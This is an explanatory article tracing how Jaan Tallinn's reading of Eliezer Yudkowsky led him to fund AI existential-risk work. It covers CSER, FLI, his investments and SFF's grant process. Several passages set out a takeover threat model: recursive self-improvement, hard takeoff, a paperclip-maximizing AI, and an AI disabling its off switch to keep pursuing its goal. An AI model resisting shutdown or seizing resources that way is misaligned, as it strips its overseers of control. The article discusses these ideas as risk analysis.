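# How reading Eliezer Yudkowsky turned Jaan Tallinn toward AI risk

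## Who are Tallinn and Yudkowsky, and what did Tallinn read?

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype, the internet-calling service. He later became one of the main private funders of work on existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. He credits his turn to this work to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence whose essays he found online in the late 2000s. Yudkowsky argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably be bad for them unless its makers took great care over its goals. Tallinn read his work at length, met him in 2009, and decided that the argument deserved far more attention than it was getting.

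Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia and began a physics degree in 1990, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. In an autobiographical piece for Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, he recalls that he and some classmates had written a simple action game the year before and sold it to Sweden. He thinks they got about $5,000, which was a fortune because the rouble was rapidly losing value. He spent about a decade in games. Then graphics cards arrived, storytelling became more important relative to programming, and he and his colleagues moved into internet work. There they met the entrepreneurs Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis. Together they built Kazaa, a file-sharing network that got them into legal trouble, and eventually Skype.

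Journalists tend to call Tallinn a co-founder of Skype, as *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science, does. "Founding engineer" is more exact and close to what he called himself in his first email to Yudkowsky. Skype began in late 2002 as a project inside Joltid, a company Zennström and Friis had founded. It became a separate company a few months later, and seven people got founding shares, so all seven could be called co-founders. But Tallinn calls Zennström and Friis the main founders, and he seems not quite to count himself as a founder when he speaks of "myself and the founders" selling their shares to eBay in September 2005.

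Tallinn kept working at Skype after the sale until 2009, when he and the company were on opposite sides of a lawsuit over technology licensing. He returned half a year later, found that the company had carried on without him, and gradually left.

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He worked outside both universities and the technology industry. The science writer John Horgan noted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that Yudkowsky never attended college. Yudkowsky published much of his work on Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson also wrote, and in 2009 he moved his writing to a new site, LessWrong.

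### The essay and the blog posts

Accounts of Tallinn's conversion cite two different bodies of writing. According to Popular Science, he came across an online essay, "Staring into the Singularity", in 2007 and was hooked. The Singularity here means the point at which smarter-than-human minds take control of events and the future becomes unpredictable. He then discovered that Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand articles and blog posts. He wrote a program to collect them, sort them by date and format them for his iPhone, and spent most of a year reading them.

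Yudkowsky was seventeen when he published the essay in November 1996, and he was not trying to alarm anyone, although its opening sounds like a warning. The opening runs from the first self-copying molecule through the printing press to the computer, and ends with the forecast that "in less than thirty years, it will end". The magazine explains "it" as human civilization. The announcement Yudkowsky sent out at the time, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, describes an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible a smarter-than-human being would be, and advertises an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

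One part of the later argument, about the pace of progress, already appears in a passage that the blogger Papworth reproduced. Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and asks what happens once the researchers are computer programs. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), by which point speed has in theory gone to infinity. This argument leaves open what the fast machines would do.

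Yudkowsky was optimistic on that point when he wrote the essay. He was sure that the "Powers", his word for superhuman minds, would be ethical, and took this to mean that he would survive and become one. Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he admitted that large chunks of the essay were wrong. He now thought the Powers might be ethical and still take people apart for spare atoms. He wanted to press on anyway, because humanity would die out some day and might as well die giving birth to something greater. So he accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone well before he saw this as a reason to slow down. His next large project, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), set out how to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution for the purpose. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

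The text said to have hooked Tallinn therefore did not contain the argument that persuaded him. It may well have caught his interest, but the case for danger must have come from later work. Tallinn's recollection fits this. When asked in 2018 which early arguments had moved him most, he named recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement makes the next one easier. He said he had read about it on Overcoming Bias.

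Yudkowsky described his change of mind on the same blog in September 2008. He started out hostile to any talk of technological risk. At nine he had read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to the environmental pessimists of the 1960s and 1970s, which left him "allergized" against people who said that technology had risks as well as benefits (Yudkowsky, *Raised in Technophilia*, 2008). When he met the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, he resolved to spend his life creating one. Someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. Yudkowsky recalled in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) that the answer seemed obvious to him: ethics takes intelligence, so superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

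In 1997 Yudkowsky tried to turn the hunch into a proof, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He argued that life either has a meaning or has none. If it has none, every outcome has a value of zero, so that possibility doesn't affect any calculation of what to do, and one should act as though life has a meaning. Humans have failed to discover that meaning but a superintelligence could, so building one is right. He answered the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity by saying that either wiping out humanity is right, or nothing is right and the objection defeats itself.

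He came to think his mistake was treating "should" as a force that would bind any mind clever enough to work out what was right. Without that assumption, the proof fails, because a machine could understand perfectly well what people mean by "right" and have no tendency to act on it.

Yudkowsky dates his full reversal to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and saw what they would have done if anyone had built them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that good intentions and careful reasons for haste give no protection, since "Nature was allowed to kill me". He stopped planning to write code and began asking what he would need to know first. On his website, he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes the essay that caught Tallinn's eye. If Tallinn's program picked up the early pieces, reading in order of date would have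 shown him Yudkowsky's enthusiasm before the retraction.

### The argument, step by step

The argument dates to 1965, before either man's career began. The British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can. In Yudkowsky's summary in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a sufficiently advanced machine builds a smarter version of itself, which builds one smarter still, until the result vastly exceeds human intelligence. Good added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that later readers often dropped.

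Yudkowsky's recursive self-improvement is this loop running inside a single system. In late 2008, he predicted in *What I Think, If Not Why* that an AI able to improve itself would rapidly reach nearly the limits of its hardware. A jump too fast for people to react to is called a hard takeoff. The most disputed step is whether the loop would run that fast. A reader objected in a comment on the post that an AI might be able to improve only some parts of itself and then get stuck. Hanson was also doubtful, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog that winter. The institute later published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

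They disagreed about how much each improvement to an AI would help it find the next one. Suppose an improvement worth 10 units lets the AI find another worth 5, then another worth 2.5, and so on. The total gain levels off at 20. If each improvement instead leads to one at least as large, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop, such as hardware, stops it. The outcome depends on the ratio between successive gains, which Yudkowsky calls the return on cognitive reinvestment, and nobody in 2008 had measured it.

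Speed alone doesn't make an AI harmful, so the argument also depends on a claim about goals, and Yudkowsky's claim is the opposite of what he had believed in 1997. He later set out the argument as a numbered list of statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, which of them he denied. The first, as Caplan (2016) quotes it, is the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AIs are "not automatically nice". Caplan accepted this. The second is that an AI can do harm without hating anyone. Yudkowsky's example is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. Human bodies consist of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so it would make fewer if it left people alive.

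Tallinn also has a more everyday example, which he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded in 2014, has posted the text of a talk in which he imagines a programmer telling a self-driving car to get from A to B as quickly as possible. The passengers arrive covered in vomit, with police helicopters behind them. Telling the car to obey the speed limit hardly helps, he adds, because it will still accelerate and brake as hard as it can.

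A simple calculation supports his claim. For a car that speeds up at rate *a*, cruises at the limit *v* and brakes at rate *a*, a trip of length *d* takes *d*/*v* + *v*/*a*, so a larger *a* always shortens the trip. Over one kilometre at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), gentle driving at 2 metres per second squared takes about 78 seconds, and near-emergency driving at 8 takes about 73. A human driver would not make passengers sick to save five seconds. The car does because the programmer mentioned time and speed but forgot comfort. Tallinn states the same general rule as Russell, that a system pursuing a goal will tend to push a variable the goal leaves free to an extreme, which is likely to be bad for people.

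With a car, the programmer sees what went wrong and fixes the code. The danger comes from combining the two halves of the argument, because a system that has far surpassed human ability may not allow a second try. Tallinn says in the same talk that programmers are badly placed to see this, since they are used to being able to stop a program and debug it. He explains to Edge that a system able to model its makers will work out that there is an off switch. Whatever its goal, it will have a reason to disable the switch, since it cannot reach the goal once they have turned it off. The error would not disappear as the machine improved, either. Yudkowsky argues that a mind that can rewrite itself precisely will tend to keep its original goals, so the first one able to improve itself might determine everyone's future.

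Tallinn concluded from his reading that "the default outcome from AI is not necessarily good". This is milder than a prediction of doom. The default outcome is what happens if developers make machines more capable without putting special effort into their goals. Yudkowsky thought this would almost certainly end badly, because people could live with only a tiny fraction of the goals a machine might have. His early name for a machine with acceptable goals was Friendly AI.

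### Why Tallinn gave him a hearing

A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* told Yudkowsky that AI researchers ignored him because his method was "misguided to the point of silliness and vague to the point of uselessness". Yudkowsky's credentials gave little reason to disagree, but Tallinn judged arguments by their logic, a habit he says came from programming. A computer can carry out a billion steps and its output will still follow from the input, so he trusts logic even when it leads to an unpleasant conclusion. In the Future of Life Institute talk, he said that if an argument is precise enough that someone could in principle turn it into code, it should be judged on its merits, whoever makes it. He looks for a bug in the argument, and if he can't find one, he believes it partly but not completely.

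The test explains why Tallinn drove out to meet a stranger with no degree, but it is less clear that Yudkowsky's case passed it. Checking an argument's steps for bugs does not check its inputs, and the most important input, how much each improvement helps with the next, was a guess. There was also no code. As late as 2013, Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. Tallinn seems to have noticed this problem himself. In the talk where he laid down his rule, he urged the organisations working on AI safety to write code and build formal models, so that people would stop mistaking their ideas for "post-modernist babbling".

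## How did they meet, and do the accounts agree?

Overcoming Bias was an awkward place to read Yudkowsky from start to finish. His posts alternated with Hanson's and drew long comment threads, and he liked to put cryptic links in his text. Tallinn described his solution in Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026), a podcast episode he recorded with the physicist Steve Hsu in late April. His program sorted the posts by date, marked whether each link was worth clicking, and cut off every comment thread after Yudkowsky's last reply.

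A program built for that blog would have missed the much older "Staring into the Singularity", so Tallinn, reading in order, probably started with what Yudkowsky wrote after he became worried about AI. But Popular Science describes Tallinn scraping the writings "from the internet" in general, so he may also have collected older pieces from elsewhere and started with those.

According to the magazine, Tallinn emailed Yudkowsky after finishing the last of the essays. He introduced himself in lower case ("i'm jaan, one of the founding engineers of skype") and eventually wrote that preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". He wanted to help. The lower case is slight evidence that the quotation is accurate, because Tallinn's emails in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, are also in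 lower case, including the sign-off "- jaan".

Soon afterwards Tallinn flew to the San Francisco Bay Area for other meetings and met Yudkowsky at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae. Yudkowsky wore a badge with the words "speak the truth even if your voice trembles", and later explained that he wore it so that he could be picked out from the crowd if necessary. They talked for four hours. "He actually, genuinely understood the underlying concepts and the details," Yudkowsky told Popular Science, adding that this was very rare. Tallinn then wrote a cheque for $5,000 to the Singularity Institute.

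The accounts give few details of the four-hour meeting. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Tallinn says only that he tried to poke at Yudkowsky's arguments and "didn't find any holes". His exchange with Karnofsky two years after the meeting shows more clearly how he handled an objection.

Karnofsky asked why a superhuman machine would have to act at all. He imagined an "oracle" that works out what would follow from an action and prints the answer, much as Google Maps gives directions without driving the car. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered" and came back the next day with three possibilities:

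- The oracle can't predict what changes to its own code would do. Then it isn't really more powerful than its makers, and there is no takeoff.
- It can predict the effects, and it makes the changes. This is recursive self-improvement again.
- It could improve itself but doesn't. Tallinn thought this unstable, because someone could connect the oracle to a trivial program with a goal. The program might keep asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send it.

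Karnofsky replied that an oracle would need no special mechanism to hold it back, since it would just be a program that prints predictions. He was more worried about a person using one to gain control of the world. Tallinn accepted that his wording had been poor and that research on Friendly AI would probably not help much once such an oracle existed. But he still thought self-improvement was the more likely route, because it is easier to build a superintelligent program with the help of its own early versions. When Karnofsky pressed him further, he said he was "not too well versed on the intricacies" and hoped to discuss the objections with the philosopher Nick Bostrom the following week.

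By 2011, Tallinn had long been convinced, but he was still hearing objections that were new to him. "Didn't find any holes" probably makes the first meeting sound tidier than it was.

### Five accounts side by side

Tallinn told the story to AI researchers on 4 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists him as a speaker in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Yudkowsky on the panel. He gave his Edge interview the same year, and in 2018 he talked about his early influences in an on-stage interview in San Francisco. The table lists these alongside his conversation with Hsu and the Popular Science profile by the journalist Mara Hvistendahl. The Guardian ran a version of her profile in March 2019, which repeats the same testimony.

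| Account | When he began reading | What he read first | What led him to write | When and where they met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to AI researchers, January 2015 (Future of Life Institute) | "2007 or 2008" | Yudkowsky's writings; he names none | He saw an important argument and wanted to find out more; he doesn't mention an email | March 2009, in a franchise café beside a California highway |
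| Edge, 2015 | During the Skype lawsuit, which he dates to 2009 | Yudkowsky's writings; he names none | Not given | 2009; no place given |
| On-stage interview, 2018 | Not given | Not given; he singles out Overcoming Bias posts on recursive self-improvement as the most persuasive | Not given | Not given |
| Popular Science, Winter 2018 | 2007 | "Staring into the Singularity" | He had finished the last essay and wanted to help | Nine years before the 2018 interview, at a Panera Bread in Millbrae |
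| Hsu, recorded April 2026 | 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype | Yudkowsky's essays; he describes the ones on Overcoming Bias | Yudkowsky could write faster than he could read | 2009; no place given |

The year of the meeting is the firmest detail in the table. It also fits what Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023, that he had met Yudkowsky "almost exactly 14 years ago". Upcarta's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* (2023), a listing of the episode, dates it to 13 April, and the conversation discusses at length an open letter from March of that year. Fourteen years earlier was late March or early April 2009, very close to the month he gave in Puerto Rico.

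The accounts also agree on the place, since a Panera Bread is a franchise café. The four hours appear in both the 2015 talk and the profile. Tallinn has always credited the same source. In May 2011 he told Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and in 2026 he still called Yudkowsky "the guy who kind of brought me into this topic".

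The agreement between these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of it comes from Tallinn's memory. Hvistendahl spoke to both men, but she quotes Yudkowsky on the meeting only to praise how well Tallinn understood the subject. The best outside check is the Puerto Rico talk, because Tallinn gave the month, the café and the badge in a session where Yudkowsky was a panellist and could have corrected him.

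### When he started reading

Tallinn is unsure of the year. In 2026 he said 2008, then wondered whether it was "even 2007". The magazine profile gives 2007 without qualification.

The date of the meeting suggests that Tallinn did most of the reading a little later. According to the profile, he read for the better part of a year, emailed Yudkowsky at the end and flew over soon after. If that means nine to eleven months, and the meeting was in March 2009, he began in the spring or early summer of 2008. He could still have come across the first essay in late 2007 if he took a few months to start reading in earnest or to send the email.

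The account in Edge is harder to reconcile with the date of the meeting. Tallinn says there that he was looking for other important things to do during the Skype lawsuit, which he puts in 2009, and ended up reading Yudkowsky. Even if the lawsuit had started on New Year's Day, he would have had at most three months before the meeting to read a thousand essays. That is about eleven a day, so he can't have begun during the lawsuit.

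Tallinn may have read more during the suit, which gave him half a year away from his usual work. Looking back from 2015, he could easily have merged the months before the meeting with the months after it. He designed the program around Overcoming Bias, which Yudkowsky left in 2009. That also fits with Tallinn having started reading before Yudkowsky left, but it doesn't prove it, since the old posts stayed online.

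The lawsuit also bears on whether Tallinn still had a job. The profile goes straight from the sale of his shares to his "casting about for something to do", which misleadingly suggests that he had left. He told Hsu that he was still at Skype but starting to look for what to do next, which agrees with the gradual exit he described to Edge. He was already rich, but he kept working for the company while he read Yudkowsky.

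### What made him write

The profile and the 2026 interview give different reasons for Tallinn's email to Yudkowsky. According to the profile, he wrote because he had read everything Yudkowsky had written. In the interview, he had kept reading until he realized that "this man can write faster than I can read", so he stopped waiting and emailed him.

The second reason can't be literally true if the profile's figures are even roughly right. Yudkowsky had written a little over a thousand pieces when Tallinn discovered him, and Tallinn read them in less than a year, at about three a day or more. To stay ahead of him, Yudkowsky would have had to publish as many pieces in that year as in his whole career until then. Tallinn was surely joking, or remembering how it felt to be halfway through. But because the blog was still running, "finishing" can only have meant catching up for the moment. He may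 have been nearly up to date, with new posts still arriving, when he decided it would be quicker to talk to Yudkowsky.

The accounts differ more importantly on when he became convinced. Popular Science says the articles convinced him, and the email supports this, since it declares agreement before the two had met. Tallinn usually gives the meeting a larger role. In Puerto Rico he said he had detected "the presence of an important logical argument" in the writings and left the café convinced that it was strong enough to take seriously. He told Hsu he was "sold" after meeting Yudkowsky.

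The email is the better evidence on this point because it dates from the time, while the rest is recollection. It suggests that Tallinn agreed the problem was among the most important in the world, but he may still have wanted to know whether Yudkowsky understood it and whether giving him money would do any good. The meeting seems to have settled those questions. Tallinn gave the $5,000 afterwards, a cautious sum for a man who had sold his stake in Skype.

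The Singularity Institute told GiveWell (2011) that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal. That suggests more thorough testing than Tallinn's own accounts, which mention a single conversation with Yudkowsky.

### The details that appear only once

Several of the most vivid details appear in only one account. The badge is mentioned only in the Puerto Rico talk, the size of the cheque and the text of the email only in Popular Science, and the trimmed comment threads only in the 2026 interview, some seventeen years after the event. None of these details contradicts the other accounts. Tallinn's more general remarks are also consistent with the cheque, since he told Edge that he started by donating money and told The Cognitive Revolution that he sent the institute "some money".

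Tallinn told another anecdote twice, four years apart, which gives some idea of how well he remembers such things. In May 2011 he told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, had said at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". In the 2015 talk he repeated the punchline almost word for word, but described the conference only as one of the first AI conferences he attended. He may have dropped the name to save time. Still, the change suggests that he remembers a good line better than its setting. If so, his memory of the slogan on the badge is more trustworthy than his memory of the year he opened the first essay.

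### How other people's accounts shift the dates

Writers who mention the story in passing tend to get the chronology wrong, some dating events too early and others too late. Danaylov (2016), in *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on AI and the Singularity*, introduces Tallinn as someone who has spent time and money on existential risk "for the past 10 years". That would mean since 2006, which is earlier than any date Tallinn gives for first reading Yudkowsky and three years before the first cheque. The figure is presumably a round number.

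Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) refers to the fortune Tallinn made "selling Skype in 2009". eBay bought Skype in 2005, so he had had the money for more than three years when he met Yudkowsky. The mistake matters a little because it puts the sale and the meeting in the same year, which makes Tallinn look like a newly rich man in search of a cause.

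The most common mistake is to date Tallinn's first reading of Yudkowsky to the year they met. Nathan Labenz, the host of the Cognitive Revolution, makes it in his episode with Tallinn. He says in his introduction that Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's writing "circa 2009". Tallinn then says that he found the writings at the end of his time at Skype, and mentions fourteen years only in connection with the meeting. Labenz subtracts the fourteen years to get 2009, and a few minutes later tells Tallinn that it all "started with a series of blog posts in 2009". When Labenz interviewed Tallinn on stage in 2018, he said Tallinn had first got involved eight years earlier. That gives 2010, the year Labenz himself first met Tallinn. Both dates leave out the long period in which Tallinn read a thousand essays before emailing Yudkowsky, and so make it seem that he changed his mind almost at once.

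## What did Tallinn do with his money and reputation?

When Tallinn wrote his first cheque in 2009, the Singularity Institute already had a rich backer in Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. But Tallinn recalled in the Future of Life Institute talk that almost no influential people apart from Thiel paid attention to its arguments, and he thought he could help change that. He doesn't remember making a plan. Looking back in 2015, he saw two "handles" he had pulled. He attached his reputation to the argument to reach people who judge an idea by who holds it, and he invested in AI companies so that they would listen to him. His largest donations came later.

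### The taxi and the Cambridge centre

Tallinn's reputation from Skype got him in front of audiences around the world, though he called persuading them "a fairly uphill battle". His best result came from a cab he shared in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011 with Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an article for the New York Times, Price (2013) recalls Tallinn saying he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases kills very roughly one person in five in rich countries.

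Price already knew Martin Rees, the cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, who had been warning about other technologies, especially biotechnology, and he introduced him to Tallinn in Cambridge. When Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued to thank Tallinn for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren. The three men then founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Popular Science dates this to 2012 and puts Tallinn's initial outlay at close to $200,000. Price was still describing a project to establish the centre in January 2013, so it was probably at an early stage.

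Tallinn has since cited the article as evidence that lending his reputation worked. On stage in San Francisco in 2018, he said Price had explicitly explained what made him start taking existential risk seriously. By Tallinn's account, Price had heard the arguments many times before, but now somebody with a practical reputation in software believed them.

Price wrote that he already knew of the suggestion that AI might be dangerous and had heard of the intelligence explosion. But he had never met anyone who found the issue as pressing as Tallinn did, least of all somebody from the software business with his feet "so firmly on the ground". He was intrigued, and impressed that Tallinn was doing something about it. Tallinn's background clearly got his attention, but Price never says that it made the argument more likely to be true.

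Price also never mentions Yudkowsky. He credits the intelligence explosion to I. J. Good, whom he introduces as a Cambridge-trained colleague of Alan Turing. He describes machines with simple goals, such as producing IKEA furniture, that seize the resources people need to live. This is very close to Yudkowsky's paperclip example, but Price attributes it only to "people who worry about these things". Leaving Yudkowsky out was not improper, since Good had the idea first and a newspaper article has little room for intellectual history. But Times readers would have learned only that the worry came from a founder of Skype and a colleague of Turing, not that Yudkowsky, a self-taught blogger, had persuaded Tallinn.

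Price's own argument differs from the one Tallinn had read on Overcoming Bias because it doesn't require an AI to improve itself at great speed. He argues that human intelligence evolved under tight limits, since the head has to fit through the birth canal and the body has limited energy. Human dominance rests on that intelligence, which has hardly changed for thousands of years. Machines need not share those limits, so they may come to control the environment better than people do. Price is still less worried than Tallinn. He had seen no strong case for the pessimism he heard from Tallinn in the taxi, but also no compelling reason to expect humanity to come through in good shape.

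The founders seem to have wanted somewhat different things from the centre. Price presents its broad remit as a response to real disagreement, and mentions a Cambridge zoologist who was far more worried about designer bacteria than about AI. Tallinn told Popular Science that the centre's work on climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons was "really just gateway drugs" that might lead people to worry about AI. In Puerto Rico he said the centre's name was "strategically chosen", and joked that its main contribution was to answer the question "existential risks? says who?"

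In 2015, Tallinn told an AI safety conference that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had "pretty much" solved the reputational problem. He was less satisfied in 2018, when he said that people could discuss AI safety in public without being ostracized, but that unemployment was still the weirdest topic permissible in respectable settings.

### FLI and its letters

Two years after CSER, Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. An open letter accompanied its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and called for AI that is "robust and beneficial" as well as capable. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million that year. At the time, Tallinn mostly wanted to connect people who worried about AI with people who built it. He was wary of governments, and called politics "a very blunt instrument" whose side effects usually outweigh its intended effects.

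The demands in the later letters were much greater. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI called for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful models, but nobody paused. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that the institute had debated the wording, and had named a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible unless governments stepped in. This explanation is convenient, given that the letter failed, but it fits the text, in which FLI asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly.

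Tallinn summarizes FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence as saying that, without wide support from scientists and the public, nobody should rush to build a superintelligence that people would probably lose control of. The statement sets no fixed time period.

For a while Tallinn also tried to shape regulation by talking to legislators, both directly and through FLI. He says this hasn't got far with the current US administration, so FLI is turning to public opinion, on the theory that politicians will find it easier to act once voters want them to. This is a change for Tallinn, who once warned AI researchers about politics. He doesn't seem to enjoy the work much. He told Hsu that "now it's just a job", whereas the first ten years were fascinating because he got to discuss abstract ideas with philosophers.

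### Investing to be heard

Tallinn approached Demis Hassabis without an introduction, much as he had approached Yudkowsky. In early 2011 he watched Hassabis present his research at a conference and walked up to him afterwards. Hassabis was building DeepMind, a London company that aimed at general-purpose AI. Their conversation led Tallinn to invest in the company and then join its board. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, told Tallinn that Skype had the nice side effect of giving him "a reason to be in the room".

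Tallinn was sometimes uncomfortable being so close to DeepMind's work. Over lunch, Hassabis once showed him a video on an iPad of DeepMind's AI playing the Atari game Breakout, in which the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball. The AI had learned to send the ball behind the wall. Tallinn admired this as a technologist, but he also thought he was watching a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin, with the sudden display of an ability that nobody had expected.

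He later repeated the approach on a smaller scale with Vicarious, another AI start-up. He described his strategy as investing in companies so he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about safety to anyone who would listen. In 2015 he thought it was working. DeepMind and Vicarious had both signed FLI's open letter, and DeepMind had played a key role in organizing the conference. The help with the conference is better evidence than the signatures, because signing a letter requires almost nothing of a company. Tallinn shares the credit with Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund, who pressed the same concerns at DeepMind.

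Anthropic was a stranger choice, because Tallinn had said in the 2018 interview that companies which planned to do fundamental AI research and turn the results into a commercial advantage almost never succeeded. He said the two aims conflicted, and that the successful groups had been in universities or in protected parts of rich companies. Three years later he led the first funding round for Anthropic, a new company that planned to combine research and business in much the same way. This time he turned down a board seat. He told Hsu that it would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at places like FLI.

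By April 2026, Tallinn had little say at Anthropic. The company had just held back its Claude Mythos model from general release, and Hsu asked whether he had played a part. "Not directly," Tallinn said. He explained that the board had grown, so each stakeholder had less of a voice, and that events moved too fast for someone living elsewhere to follow. He called the delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not regulate themselves. This is awkward for his theory of influence, because he had helped start the company but had no direct part in the best example of restraint he could name. He also said he didn't think he could make any of the AI companies do something it didn't want to do.

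In the same interview, Tallinn said Hassabis used to have a plan to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use the lead to make the technology safer. The plan broke down once there were rivals close behind, whom Tallinn lists as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tallinn had invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. He may well think backing Anthropic was still right, since it was also the company that held back a model. But by his own account, his investments helped create the race he now wants to slow down.

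### From seed money to a grant-making system

Tallinn's donations were modest for most of the first decade. By late 2018 he had given MIRI more than $600,000 and the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, more than $310,000, according to Popular Science. He was supporting 11 organizations. He would give a little seed money to anyone who seemed smart and well-intentioned, then more if they stuck around and did useful work.

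Tallinn decided to scale up his giving in 2017. He explained, half-jokingly, that he saw a significant chance that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, so there was no point in having the most money when money became meaningless. To help him give it away faster, he asked the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit set up to assist research groups in the field, to "institutionalize" him. He said in 2018 that he couldn't easily give BERI more, because his share of its funding would become too large.

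In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020), he publicly committed to giving a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024, set at 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. The low in 2021 was $718.11, which made the minimum $14.4 million, and *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) reports $22 million in grants. In 2024 the low was $2,100 and the minimum $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants, plus $2 million for administration and software. The $51 million consists of what he calls "endpoint grants", meaning money for groups that do the work themselves, while the 2021 figure also includes $1.9 million for organizations that pass money on.

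### How the S-process divides the money

Much of this money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has run grant rounds since late 2019. Tallinn doesn't read through hundreds of applications and pick the winners. He pays for the round and lets a panel of "recommenders" direct the money, using software that works out how far to follow each of them. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains the main steps:

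1. A group applies. To be sure of an evaluation, it first has to win a "speculation grant", an advance that SFF can pay before the round is over.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each group. The curve gives the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how fast the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
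4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which express how much he values letting each of them direct a first dollar, a millionth dollar and so on.
5. The software simulates many ways of delegating the money and produces a recommended sum for each group.
6. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

A simplified example shows how the curves determine who gets the money. Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar for a research lab is worth 10 points, with the value falling steadily to zero at $200,000. The first dollar for a policy group is worth 5 points, falling steadily to zero at $100,000. If the recommender has $100,000 to direct, all of it goes to the lab, because even the last dollar there is worth 5 points, as much as the first dollar for the policy group. With $200,000, the lab gets $150,000 and the policy group gets $50,000, because another dollar would then be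 worth 2.5 points at either one.

If a colleague thinks the lab is useless, the lab might get nothing in a vote. Here it keeps its money, because the colleague spends a separate share of the budget elsewhere. The system therefore favours groups that somebody is enthusiastic about over groups that everyone finds acceptable.

In 2025 SFF partly offset this with a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from this average and only modest sums from the human panels. The three human panels were a Main Track of six people, and a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track of three each. Recommenders on the two smaller panels often supported work outside their themes. SFF expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million, but it directed $14 million.

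The eight largest recommendations of the round, in thousands of dollars, make the disagreements visible. The Fairness Track gave nothing to any of them.

| Recipient | Total | Main Track | Freedom Track | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (forecasting) | 2,035 | 1,530 | 361 | 144 |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,635 | 958 | 584 | 93 |
| MIRI | 1,607 | 46 | 1,561 | 0 |
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | 1,500 | 1,423 | 77 | 0 |
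| Lightcone Infrastructure | 1,311 | 1,245 | 26 | 40 |
| Palisade Research | 1,133 | 477 | 441 | 216 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | 1,022 | 274 | 749 | 0 |
| PIBBSS (research on intelligent behaviour) | 1,014 | 12 | 1,002 | 0 |

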